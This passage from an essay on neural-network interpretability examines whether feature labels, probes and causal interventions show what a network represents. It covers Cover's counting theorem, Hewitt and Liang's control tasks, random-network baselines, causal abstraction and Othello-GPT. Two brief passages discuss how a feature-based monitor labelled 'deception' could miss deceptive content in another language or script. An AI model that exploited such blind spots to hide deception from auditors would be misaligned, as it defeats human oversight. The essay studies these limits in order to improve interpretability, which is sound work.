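The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction *x̂*. The second adds up the sizes of the entries in *z*, so a larger λ more heavily penalizes using many features at once. Some designs drop the second term and keep only the largest few entries of *z*.

These formulas don't refer to horses or anything else in the world, so researchers have to label the features afterwards. Because there are usually tens of thousands of features, they have a language model read the examples that activate each feature most strongly and write a short description. Another language model then tests the description. In a method that Steven Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023, this second model uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Another method, called detection,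 needs less computation. It gives the judging model the description and a set of passages and asks which ones activate the feature.

### What the scores measure

Suppose the horse unit is part of an artificial network that is shown the thousand scenes described earlier. The unit fires in 90 scenes with horses, 60 with cows on dark nights and 30 others, and it doesn't fire in ten scenes with horses. Korznikov and colleagues test each label on 50 passages that activate the feature and 50 that don't. If we test the horse unit this way, and the judge applies each label perfectly, the average results are as follows.

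| Label | Right on 50 firings | Right on 50 silences | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flies | 25.0 | 44.5 | 70% |
| Horse | 25.0 | 49.4 | 74% |
| Horse or cow on a dark night | 41.7 | 49.4 | 91% |

The label "flies" scores nearly as well as "horse", although flies have no effect on the unit. The disjunction scores best, as it did when we measured mutual information. Because the test counts every mismatch against the label, it can't show that the network was wrong about a cow.

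The score also depends on the choice of scenes. If we remove the cows on dark nights, the score of "horse" rises from 74% to 87%, though the unit has not changed. If none of the scenes where the unit doesn't fire contains an animal, the much vaguer label "animal" does at least as well as "horse". Choosing a label from only the strongest examples has a similar weakness. If the unit fires hardest at horses and more weakly at cows, the top fifteen examples may contain no cows. A probe's accuracy also depends on the choice of examples, since it is the rate at which the probe's answers match people's labels on those examples.

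### Cover's counting result

A linear probe can match labels that have nothing to do with the network. In the 1960s the information theorist Thomas Cover worked out how often this is possible. His result applies to probes without the constant *b*, which divide the space by a flat surface, or hyperplane, through the origin. It assumes the points are in general position, meaning that any *d* or fewer of them are linearly independent.

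There are 2^p ways to sort *p* points into two classes. Let *C*(*p*, *d*) be the number of these labellings that some hyperplane through the origin can produce in *d* dimensions. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives the formula for *C*(*p*, *d*) by adding one point at a time.

1. Take a labelling of the first *p* points that some hyperplane produces. The new point falls on one side or the other, so the labelling extends to *p* + 1 points in at least one way.
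2. If a suitable hyperplane passes exactly through the new point, a tiny tilt puts the point on either side, so the labelling extends in both ways.
3. Making the hyperplane pass through the new point uses up one dimension of freedom, so step 2 applies to *C*(*p*, *d* − 1) labellings.
4. Therefore *C*(*p* + 1, *d*) = *C*(*p*, *d*) + *C*(*p*, *d* − 1).

Since a single point has two possible labels, repeating step 4 gives

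*C*(*p*, *d*) = 2 × [(*p*−1 choose 0) + (*p*−1 choose 1) + ... + (*p*−1 choose *d*−1)],

where "*n* choose *i*" is the number of ways to pick *i* things from *n*. When *p* is no greater than *d*, the bracket contains every such number for *p* − 1, and they add up to 2^(p−1). So *C*(*p*, *d*) = 2^p, and a hyperplane can produce every possible labelling. When *p* = 2*d*, the sum stops exactly halfway, and a hyperplane can produce half of all labellings. In two dimensions, for example, a line through the origin can produce all 4 labellings of two points, 6 of the 8 labellings of three, and 8 of the 16 labellings of four.

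For a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the formula gives these results.

| Examples | Share of all labellings that a linear probe can fit perfectly |
|---|---|
| 4,096 | 100% |
| 8,000 | 98% |
| 8,192 | 50% |
| 8,400 | 1% |
| 10,000 | Less than 1 in 10⁷⁰ |

Someone could therefore toss a coin for each of 4,096 pictures, label the heads "horse", and find a direction in the network's activity that separates heads from tails without error. This is the probe's counterpart to Newman's construction, because a matching direction always exists if the examples are few enough. The match is not evidence of representation in either case. Newman allowed any relation, but a linear probe has a fixed form, so a perfect fit to many more than 2*d* examples is very unlikely to be an accident.

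Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, also asked when the training examples determine the label of a new point. If every labelling that a hyperplane can produce is equally likely, the probability that *p* examples in *d* dimensions leave the new label undetermined is *C*(*p*, *d* − 1)/*C*(*p*, *d*). For large *d* this is close to 1 until there are 2*d* examples, and then roughly *d*/(*p* − *d*). With 12,288 examples in 4,096 dimensions, the labels of about half of all new points would still be undetermined. Cover notes that the calculation ignores the tendency of examples of the same category to cluster, which makes learning possible in practice.

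The standard precaution is to test the probe on held-out data, which are examples not used in training. A probe fitted to coin tosses will be right about half the time on new tosses. The chance of getting at least 600 of 1,000 new examples right by guessing is less than one in a billion. Accuracy well above half on held-out data therefore shows that the probe has found a real regularity and hasn't just exploited the number of dimensions.

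A probe's success on a test set doesn't show which regularity it has found. Suppose most of the horses in a collection of photographs wear saddles. If researchers divide the collection at random into a training set and a test set, most of the horses in the test set will wear saddles too, so a probe that has found a direction for saddles will pass. Even if the probe responds to horses alone, its success shows only that someone with the right weights could work out from the network's activity whether a horse is present, though the network itself may never extract this information.

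### Random tags for real words

A probe can also predict arbitrary labels well on held-out data if the labels follow a rule. Hewitt and Liang showed this in 2019 with ELMo, a language model that gives each word a vector that depends on its sentence. They trained probes to predict from these vectors which of 45 part-of-speech tags each word had. In a control task, they gave every distinct word one of the 45 tags at random and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "horse" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn this task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag, but that works on the test sentences because most of their words also occur in the training sentences.

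| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity. The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units can learn almost anything about individual words, so its accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo's vectors are organised by part of speech. On a second task, predicting which word each word depends on grammatically, a probe with a hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real structure and 93.0% on an arbitrary one.

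The control can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second. Perhaps the first layer just makes it easier to tell which word is present. Accuracy can't establish which layer better represents parts of speech, and Hewitt and Liang leave that question open.

Hewitt and Liang also say that only the probe itself can learn the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. Its method, which prompts the language model for the answers, scored 74.48% on random tags. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, that would make it the least selective of the probes compared, which conflicts with the paper's other results. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that random labels can't be encoded in the network's activity. That assumption looks wrong. If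 the activity identifies the word, and the word determines the tag, then the activity carries all the information about the tag, however arbitrary the tag is.

### Predicting, carrying information and representing

The random tags make it easy to separate three claims that reports on probes often run together.

Activity *predicts* a condition if some probe of a given kind, trained on some data, gets the condition right more often than a suitable baseline. ELMo's vectors predict the random tags, and predict them better with a larger probe.

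Activity *carries information about* a condition when the two have positive mutual information. Mutual information depends on how often the activity and the condition occur together in the data, not on any probe. A probe's success on new examples is evidence of information, but a particular probe can miss information that is there. Suppose two units are each on or off at random, and the condition holds when exactly one of them is on. Together the units determine whether the condition holds, but a linear probe can get at most three of the four cases right.

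ELMo does not *represent* the random tags. Hewitt and Liang invented them after ELMo was trained, so the network can't have learned to use them, and an output that failed to fit them wouldn't be mistaken for that reason. On any theory that appeals to function or use, representation requires some such use or standard for error in addition to information. The conclusion doesn't depend on which of these theories is right, since it's hard to think of any plausible account on which ELMo represented the tags before anyone had made them up.

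A defender of probes might point out that parts of speech, unlike random tags, help to predict the next word, so a language model would benefit from keeping track of them. This is a good reason to suspect that ELMo represents parts of speech, but it rests on what the network needs to do its job. The probe's 97% accuracy shows only that the network contains the information that such a use would require.

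### Labels for random networks

If a high score showed that the network had learned a feature, networks that have learned nothing should score badly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) on Pythia, a family of language models with between 70 million and about 7 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, trained sparse autoencoders on the resulting activity, and had a language model label 100 features from each autoencoder. They scored each label by how well a judge given the label could recognise correctly marked tokens.

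In many settings, especially with the larger models, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones. As a control, Heap and colleagues also fed a trained network a fresh random vector each time a token appeared, and scores fell to about chance. This suggests that the other scores depend on each token having a consistent starting vector. Even a network with random weights gives a token the same starting vector every time, and its layers don't destroy this information. A feature can therefore respond to a single word, which makes it easy to label.

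The samples that Heap and colleagues publish support this explanation. In a Pythia model with random weights, one feature responds to the token "Stark" in Starkville, Tony Stark and a company called Stark Raving Solutions. The language model that wrote the labels said this feature responds to nouns for individuals or entities "possessing or having authority over something". In a model at the very start of training, a feature that responds to the word "papers" got a label about academic and court documents.

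Heap and colleagues found a difference between the trained and random networks that did not appear in the average scores. They measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, and some features responded to many different tokens and still matched their labels. In random models the spread stayed low, and the features that responded to more tokens tended to have worse labels. The experiment shows that a high average score can come from features that only detect words, not that labels for trained networks are worthless.

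Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the sparse autoencoder but not the language model. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, and with autoencoders of 73,728 features. In one version, each feature's direction started at random and could move no more than about 37 degrees from there. The labels for these features scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder of the same design.

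A shift of 37 degrees leaves a lot of room for learning, so this is less damning than it sounds. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, with a cosine typically about 0.02. A feature that moves by 37 degrees can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction originally perpendicular to it, about thirty times the typical value. Stricter versions mostly did worse. When the weights that decide which inputs activate a feature were random and fixed, only about 30% of features had labels that scored above 0.7.

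One of the strict versions still did well on a different test, in which researchers pick the single feature that best separates, say, positive reviews from negative ones. With all 73,728 directions random and fixed, the average accuracy was 0.70 at one setting, the same as for the ordinary autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues comment that among so many features, some will correlate with a concept by chance. If a random direction happens to line up with the difference between positive and negative reviews, the correlation is real and will hold on new reviews too, so testing on held-out data won't show that the match arose by chance.

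They also built artificial data from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space to check whether autoencoders recover them. When some directions were much more common than others, three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, although the autoencoders accounted for 71% of the variance in the data. The fourth design recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activity fairly well from features other than those that produced it.

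### The same meaning in another script

A label can be accurate on the data it was based on but inaccurate on other data. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested this with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A fixed rule converts one alphabet into the other, so the script of a sentence can change while its words and meaning stay the same. Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, ran them through Google's Gemma-3-27B, and looked up the labels of its features in Neuronpedia, a public directory.

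Karne kept only features whose labels described a topic and that were active for both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. He then counted how often these features were inactive for other versions of the sentence.

| Layer | English reworded | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features failed to activate on Serbian sentences about four times as often as on reworded English ones. One feature labeled "Olympic athletes" was active for three of the four versions of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier, but not for the version in Serbian Cyrillic.

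The comparison with English probably exaggerates the problem. Karne chose the features because they responded to English originals, and says himself that this favours English. He also recorded activity only at the last token of each sentence, and translation can change which word comes last. The comparison between the scripts has neither weakness, and there the gap grew from almost nothing at layer 16 to 9 percentage points at layer 53. Karne suggests that the features work best on the forms of language that the model met most often in training, and Serbian Cyrillic is rare on the web. (A more general feature might take over when a specific one is silent, which he did not test.)

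Rewording a sentence within one language can also turn a feature off. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) examines autoencoders that keep only the *k* most active features for each input and set the rest to zero. If *k* is 32 and someone rephrases a sentence, a feature that drops from 32nd to 33rd place is set to zero, even if its response has hardly changed. The paper finds that these losses are concentrated in rare features and can be predicted from how close a feature is to the cutoff. Whether a feature counts as active therefore depends partly on how strongly other features respond to the same input.

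Training the same autoencoder again from different random starting values can produce different features. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that features that reappear across training runs have labels with noticeably higher detection scores. Even among labels that scored above 0.7, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of those for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. Reappearing is some evidence that a feature is more than an accident of training. It isn't evidence that the language model uses the feature, because every run learns from the same model activity and can find the same unused pattern.

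### Features of the activations and features of the model

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a forum post from the research organisation Apollo Research, generalises this worry. It distinguishes features of the activations, which are patterns that help to describe a layer's activity, from features of the model, which the model's own computations depend on. The post argues that anyone who analyses one layer's activity in isolation is likely to find features of the activations, and it gives several examples in which the two kinds of feature differ.

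In the simplest example, a network receives two numbers, *x* and *y*, which lie on a complicated curve in all the available data. The network has not learned this and treats the numbers as independent. Anyone who studies its activity will find the curve and may think it important, but the curve is only a property of the data. Real data contain far more regularities than any network can learn to use, and many of them will show up in its activity. Similarly, the rat made no use of the match between the sizes of its place cells and distances from the door.

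In another example, a layer represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. A sparse autoencoder with four features could learn *blue*, *red*, *square* and *circle*, which are the features of the model. But every object would then activate two features, and training penalises feature activity. If colour and shape are directions of length 1 at right angles, describing a blue square as *blue* plus *square* adds 2 to the penalty, whereas a single feature for blue squares adds only √2 (about 1.41). Training will therefore favour four combined features. The label "blue square" would fit one of them perfectly, even though no later layer uses that combination as a feature.

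A network may also produce activity as a by-product that later layers don't use. Suppose ten units compute the square of a number, and the next layer receives a single weighted sum of their activities. Only one direction in the ten-dimensional space of activity then affects the next layer. But all ten units vary with the number, so a label can fit activity along other directions very well even though that activity has no effect. One has to look at the layer's outgoing weights to find the direction that matters.

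The argument depends on constructed cases, and how often real networks resemble them is an empirical question. A commenter on *activation space interpretability may be doomed*, apparently one of its authors, agrees that the argument is not conclusive. Describing a network in more or less detail than it uses may also sometimes be helpful, just as a biologist can describe an animal at the level of cells or of organs. But the biologist knows that both levels are real, whereas someone who sees only one layer's activity can't tell whether a finer description is of the network or of its data.

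There is a further doubt about whether every feature of the model would have a label even if we could find them all. According to the strong feature hypothesis, a network represents each thing it keeps track of by a direction of its own, and each such direction has a meaning that people can state without mentioning the rest of the network. The weaker claim that networks represent many things by directions has good support. The strong hypothesis has several problems:

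- It assumes that the world divides into simple concepts. It is unclear whether *dog* is a simple concept or a combination of breeds, and so whether a network ought to have one feature for dogs, one for greyhounds, or both.
- Some steps in a computation don't correspond to anything in the input. A program that repeats an operation keeps a count of the repetitions, and examples of text that make the counter high may have nothing obvious in common.
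- A system can know something without storing it anywhere in particular. A chess program that searches many moves ahead may reliably prefer one move to another, though no part of it encodes the reason. Dennett calls such knowledge tacit.

The examples show that a complete list of labelled features might leave out much of what a network does, even if the existing labels are correct. The absence of a feature labelled "deception" would therefore be poor evidence that a model can't deceive.

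### A label as a fallible summary

Researchers who use labels can accept most of these points and reply that they never meant a label as a theory of content. On this view, the label "Olympic athletes" summarizes what tends to activate a feature. Nobody can examine 73,728 features one by one, but researchers can use summaries that are usually right to choose which few to look at first.

The evidence fits this modest view quite well. Karne checked a sample of the features that had missed Serbian sentences and found that their labels were largely accurate for the examples that activated them most strongly. He also compared the features active for an English sentence with those active for a Russian paraphrase, which shares neither its words nor its script. On average, 39% of the features active for either sentence were active for both, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences. So there is something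 beyond particular words for the labels to summarise. Korznikov and colleagues similarly present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as an argument against using them.

The modest view resembles Egan's idea that content is a gloss, but it is a weaker claim. A summary of what activates a feature need not attribute content to it, just as noting that a floorboard creaks in wet weather doesn't imply that the floorboard represents rain. The triviality objection therefore doesn't apply to the modest view.

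But a summary is less useful than people often want a label to be. Karne imagines an auditor who relies on a feature labelled "deception" to monitor a model. If the feature tracks deception mainly in English, she could miss the same content in Serbian, and she couldn't tell this from the label. He thinks the same difficulty affects natural language autoencoders, a 2026 method that translates a whole pattern of activity into a description in words. Testing the label on more languages and kinds of text solves part of the problem, but even broad tests show only when the feature is active. To say that the model represents something as deceptive, the auditor also has to find out what the later layers do with the feature, by changing its activity and observing the effects.

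## Testing labels by intervention and by error

Suppose the horse unit belongs to a network that writes captions for pictures. A researcher can change the unit's activity in three common ways and then let the later layers run as usual. Let *h* be the activity of the whole layer and *u* the feature's direction, a vector of length 1, so *u* · *h* measures how active the feature is.

- Ablation removes the feature, so *h* becomes *h* − (*u* · *h*)*u*.
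- Steering adds more of it, so *h* becomes *h* + α*u*, where the researcher picks the number α.
- An interchange intervention runs the network on two pictures, a base and a source, and gives the base the feature's activity from the source. So *h*_base becomes *h*_base + (*u* · *h*_source − *u* · *h*_base)*u*.

If the captions stop mentioning horses after ablation, the later layers depended on the feature, which correlation alone can't show. Steering tests whether extra activity is enough to put a horse into the caption of an empty field, though a large α may push the feature far beyond any level it normally reaches. An interchange intervention uses only levels that real pictures produce, and it allows a more exact prediction. If the feature means *horse*, copying its activity from a picture of a horse by a gate to a picture of a cow by a pond should produce the caption "a horse by a pond",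 not "a horse by a gate".

The same methods work on text. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) gives the example of a language model that reads "I ate these" and assigns a higher probability to "apples" than to "apple" as the next word. If editing the model's activity for "these" from plural to singular makes "apple" the more probable of the two, that is causal evidence that the model uses the activity as information about grammatical number.

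A negative result is harder to interpret. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, notes that back-up mechanisms in later layers can mask the effect of an ablation. An edit in an early layer can also move the activity so far from its usual values that the network behaves strangely for reasons unrelated to the feature.

### Harding's three conditions

Harding turns conditions that many philosophers accept into tests for language models. A pattern of activity represents a property of the input if the pattern carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the pattern could in principle misrepresent it. She calls these conditions building blocks for a theory, not a definition.

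A probe that succeeds on new examples satisfies the first condition. The second is harder to test because nobody knows how the later layers extract information from the activity. Harding therefore uses probes to stand in for the ways they could plausibly do so. An ablation counts only if it raises the uncertainty of every successful probe and leaves the answers of probes for other properties much the same. For example, if a probe's probability for "horse" drops from 0.95 to 0.6, its uncertainty rises from 0.29 bits to 0.97. If the system's output gets worse after such an ablation, the system was using the information.

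The control for other properties matters because one vehicle can carry information about many things. Harding imagines the language model BERT filling in the verb in "The man with the children ... at us". A researcher removes the information about which nouns are singular, and BERT no longer assigns a higher probability to "waves" than to "wave". But if the edit also scrambled the information about which words depend on which, the researcher hasn't shown that BERT uses grammatical number.

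A researcher can test for misrepresentation by correcting the activity and checking whether the output improves. Suppose BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and one possible explanation is that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher edits the activity until the probes' outputs shift towards "noun", leaving other properties unchanged. If the explanation is right, BERT should now give the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical. Harding argues that an interchange intervention can't replace this test, because it shows what would have happened if the activity had been as it was for another input, and that activity may also have been wrong.

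*Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the third condition, on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves. This leaves out another reason for requiring that error be possible. Without that requirement, the content can expand to cover every apparent mistake. The paper also objects to defining representation relative to a task, because the resulting claims are less general. This objection has some force, since a model may use the same activity in many tasks.

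Harding accepts that her conditions leave some indeterminacy. Two properties may be so closely correlated in the training data that no edit can change the information about one without changing the information about the other. She allows that it may then be genuinely indeterminate which of them the activity represents.

### A network that plays Othello

In the best-known experiment of this kind, from 2022, Li and colleagues trained a language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3". In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move turns over the opponent's discs that it traps. The researchers didn't tell the model the rules or show it a board, but it learned to give high probability to legal moves.

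Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activity. The probes were wrong on 1.7% of squares, or about one square per board. Goldstein and Levinstein observe that the probes could have succeeded even if the activity recorded only the list of moves, because they might have learned the rules in their own training and computed the board from the moves.

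The interventions make that explanation unlikely. Li and colleagues edited the activity so that it encoded a different board, and the model's predictions changed to suit the new board. This worked even for boards that no legal sequence of moves can produce, so the model can't have been recalling games. In another test, they left out of the training data every game that began with one particular opening move, out of the four possible. The model played those games as well as the others.

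Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet the conditions set by five leading theories of representation. Their main evidence is Othello-GPT.

| Condition | Some of their evidence |
|---|---|
| Inner states carry information about the world | Probes recover the Othello board |
| Those states affect behaviour | Editing the board changes the predicted moves |
| They support familiar patterns of reasoning | A small network learned modular addition (as on a clock face) by a general method |
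| Their structure mirrors what they represent | GPT-3 (2020) extended a few examples of colours or directions to new ones |
| They result from selection | Training keeps weights that reduce error |

This is a strong reply to the view that language models contain only surface statistics. It is a weaker argument that a particular state has a particular content, because the evidence comes from several networks, and it is easier to meet the five conditions across several networks than to meet them all in one. Othello-GPT's board states come closest to meeting them all, since they carry information about the board, affect the model's moves and arise from training. Goldstein and Levinstein also accept that structure alone doesn't settle what a state refers to.

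That problem remains even for Othello-GPT. If we draw the board in mirror image and move each square's name with it, every list of legal moves stays the same, and so does the predicted result of every intervention. The experiments therefore can't show that the model represents a square as being on the left, or even that it represents a board rather than some other collection of 64 items that changes by the same rules. An intervention acts on the vehicle, so it can't distinguish between two accounts of the vehicle's content that predict the same effects.

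### Causal abstraction

Interchange interventions can also test a claim about a whole computation. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) connect this use to an older triviality problem, raised by Putnam's argument that a stone runs a program. David Chalmers responds to that problem by requiring that the causal relations among a system's parts match those in the program. Causal abstraction makes this requirement precise. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if intervening on the algorithm and making the corresponding intervention on the network always lead to the same result.

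Consider an algorithm that receives four digits, each 0 or 1. It checks whether the first two match and whether the last two match, and it answers "yes" if those two checks agree. A small network, simplified from one of Geiger and colleagues' examples, has four inner units:

max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂), max(0, *x*₂ − *x*₁), max(0, *x*₃ − *x*₄), max(0, *x*₄ − *x*₃).

Let *d*₁ be the sum of the first two units and *d*₂ the sum of the last two. Each sum is 0 if its digits match and 1 if they don't. The output is

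max(0, |*d*₁ − *d*₂| − 0.99(*d*₁ + *d*₂)),

where 0 means "yes" and anything higher means "no".

1. The base input is 0, 0, 1, 0. The first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the algorithm answers "no". In the network *d*₁ = 0 and *d*₂ = 1, and the output is 0.01, which also means "no".
2. The source input is 0, 1, 1, 1, whose first pair doesn't match.
3. Copy the result of the first check from source to base. In the algorithm both checks now fail, so they agree and the answer becomes "yes".
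4. Copy the first two units of the network in the same way. Now *d*₁ = *d*₂ = 1, and the output is max(0, −1.98) = 0, which means "yes".

The two agree here. If they agree for every base, source and check, the network implements the algorithm in the theory's sense.

In larger networks, the units that encode the result of a check usually encode other things too, so researchers first transform the activity with a reversible alignment map φ. They compute φ(*h*) for the base and the source, copy the coordinates that stand for the check from the source to the base, apply the inverse of φ, and let the network continue. Distributed alignment search trains φ so that the network agrees with the algorithm as often as possible. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the rate of agreement on new pairs.

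### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a limit on φ the test is empty. Take any algorithm for a task and any network that performs the task. Some alignment map makes the algorithm an abstraction of the network, so long as every swapped value comes from actual inputs. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
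- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activity.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to pair one with each step of the algorithm and leave at least one spare in every layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The digit task illustrates the idea of the proof. For a network that meets the assumptions, the map can have one coordinate for the result of the first check and others that record which of the 16 inputs the network received. A swap either preserves or reverses that result, so there are 32 combinations of input and result. Sixteen of them occur in ordinary runs, where the network's answer is already right. The other 16 never occur in ordinary runs, so the map can send each one back to any unused activity that leads to the answer the algorithm requires.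 Such activity exists by the third assumption.

Just as Newman's proof starts with a chosen pairing and then defines a relation to make it an isomorphism, the theorist here chooses an algorithm and then defines a map that makes the swaps give the required answers. The new result is in one way more troubling, because the later layers really do turn the edited activity into the required answer. A causal test can still be trivial if the theorist can decide afterwards what each edit counts as.

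A map may exist but be impossible to find, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether training could find one. They used Pythia language models of four sizes and sentences in which one of two named people gives the other something. For example, one sentence says that Juana and Kristi found a mango and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one inner step, which determines whether the giver is the person named first or second. If a researcher replaces the result of that step with the result from a sentence where the first person gives, the answer should change to "Kristi".

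With a flexible, non-linear map, the swaps worked 100% of the time in models whose weights were still random. The theorem doesn't cover these models, since they can't do the task. The largest model, with 410 million parameters, began to get the answers right only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map scored nearly perfectly at every stage of training. In a separate experiment, non-linear maps scored over 80% on small untrained networks with a harder version of the digit task.

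These scores came from sentences that the map hadn't met in training, although the names in them were familiar. When Sutter and colleagues used one set of names for training and another for testing, they could no longer find a map that worked for the untrained model. For the trained model, a non-linear map still worked perfectly and a linear one fairly well. The test with new names therefore did separate a model that had learned the task from one that hadn't. (There was also one algorithm for the digit task that no map matched much better than chance. The theorem promises only that a map exists.)

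### Which maps to allow

The usual reply to the theorem is to allow only linear maps, which rotate the activity without bending it. This restriction is like choosing the relation in advance to block Newman's construction. The Pythia results give it some support. As the largest model learned the task, the linear map's score rose roughly with the model's accuracy, while the non-linear map's score was high throughout. Sutter and colleagues find it natural to count this in favour of linear maps, but admit that they can't say exactly why.

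Recent work on structured features makes the limit harder to state. Sutter and colleagues cite two papers from 2025, one reporting that language models place the days of the week around a circle, and the other that they place numbers along a helix. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced and Monday is at (1, 0). Thursday is then at about (−0.90, 0.43) and Friday at (−0.90, −0.43). Swapping only the first coordinate from Thursday into Monday gives (−0.90, 0), off the circle and halfway between Thursday and Friday. A researcher who assumed that each feature has a single direction would conclude that the swap had failed, when it had changed only one of the feature's two coordinates.

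Such a feature also has a structure that a network could use. To find the day three days after Monday, a network can rotate Monday's point three sevenths of the way around the circle. The small network in Goldstein and Levinstein's table does modular addition this way, with numbers placed on a circle. Its use of the circle is better evidence of an exploited correspondence than the circle's presence alone.

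Sutter and colleagues treat the circle as a non-linear representation. They note that others think the linear hypothesis allows features with several dimensions, provided the features combine by adding and scaling. On that reading, a linear map can handle the circle by moving both coordinates together. The dilemma in the paper's title still applies to anything a linear map can't isolate. Researchers may miss it if they forbid non-linear maps, but if they allow them, they need some other way to tell whether they have discovered a representation or invented one.

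Even linear maps can mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a copy of an ordinary English language model with one extra neuron, which registers whether a sentence's subject is male or female. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it affects nothing. Another direction in the same layer determines whether the next verb is singular or plural. To put numbers on their example, suppose the neuron has the value −2 for "man" and +2 for "woman", and the value along the verb direction is −1 for singular and +1 for plural.

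We can now treat the diagonal between the two as a single feature, with activity (neuron + verb direction)/√2. Its value is −3/√2 for "the man" and 1/√2 for "the woman". Swapping the woman's value into the man's sentence raises the neuron from −2 to 0 and the verb direction from −1 to +1. The model then continues "The man next to the counter" with "are". The subject's gender appears to control the number of the verb, though nothing in the model connects them.

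In this example, a researcher could find the fault by swapping each part separately, but in a real network they would need to know what the parts are. Sutter and colleagues found features of this kind in trained models, for grammatical agreement and for two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. They conclude that passing the swap test is necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be faithful to the model. Limiting the maps therefore rules out the specially constructed matches in the theorem, but not some false matches that already exist.

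### The cow on a dark night

The horse feature could pass all these tests and still fire at a cow on a dark night. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, and the philosopher Steve Petersen discuss almost exactly this case in their dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*. They imagine a network that cleans up noisy images. When it receives a picture of a cow at night, its horse feature becomes active, and it restores the picture as a horse.

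Wentworth warns that people who label features may think a feature has several meanings because it responds to several unrelated things, when it has one meaning and sometimes responds in error. In the detection test described earlier, the label "horse or cow on a dark night" scored higher than "horse", so a researcher who chose labels by score would include the unit's errors in its label.

To apply Harding's test for misrepresentation, we reduce the feature's activity on the dark cow, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the caption improves from "horse" to "cow". If it does, there are two possible explanations. The feature may have meant *horse* and been wrong, or it may have correctly represented a horse-like shape, from which the later layers wrongly inferred a horse. Reducing the activity would improve the caption in the second case too, because it would stop the inference.

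Better evidence would come from cases in which the shape and the animal come apart.

| Test | If the content is *horse* | If the content is *horse-like shape* |
|---|---|---|
| Add text saying that the dark animal is a cow | Activity falls | Activity stays, but the caption changes |
| Show a horse lying down behind a hedge, with "our mare" written on the gate | Activity rises | Little activity |
| Show a plywood horse in good light | Little activity | High activity |
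| Move the dark cow's activity into another picture | Later layers predict hooves, hay and a stable | Later layers predict an outline |

No single row is decisive. For instance, the feature might sit in a layer that information from the written words hasn't reached, in which case the first two tests would not be evidence about its content. But a feature that matched the left-hand column in every row would be hard to describe as a detector of shapes, and its firing at the cow would look like a mistake.

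The disjunction *horse or cow on a dark night* is harder to rule out. A reader commenting on the dialogue proposes a test based on prediction. If the observer confidently expects a horse when someone switches on a torch, and the torch reveals a cow, the observer is objectively wrong. If the observer considers brown fur and black and white patches equally likely, the disjunction may describe the content accurately.

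The first half of this is convincing. The second is less so, because a hedged prediction can also come from a state that means *horse* and is known to be unreliable. Training rewards well-judged probabilities, so later layers with no information except the unit's activity would learn to predict a horse about half the time and a dark cow about a third of the time, whichever content the unit had. The test also assumes that we know what the network's predictions are about. This assumption is fairly harmless when the output is a picture we can compare with another picture, but when the output is words, it relies on what the words mean to us.

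### Does training supply a function?

If prediction doesn't settle the content, the network's history might. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training gives functions to a network's states, as natural selection does to an animal's, because the weights that produce those states persist when they reduce error. They think it makes no difference to the theory that mutations are random and changes in training aren't, because both processes create a standard for normal and abnormal performance. Wentworth likewise says that, on this approach, a researcher should ask what a feature has been optimised to do as well as what it does. He credits the approach for addressing error at all, but doesn't necessarily endorse it.

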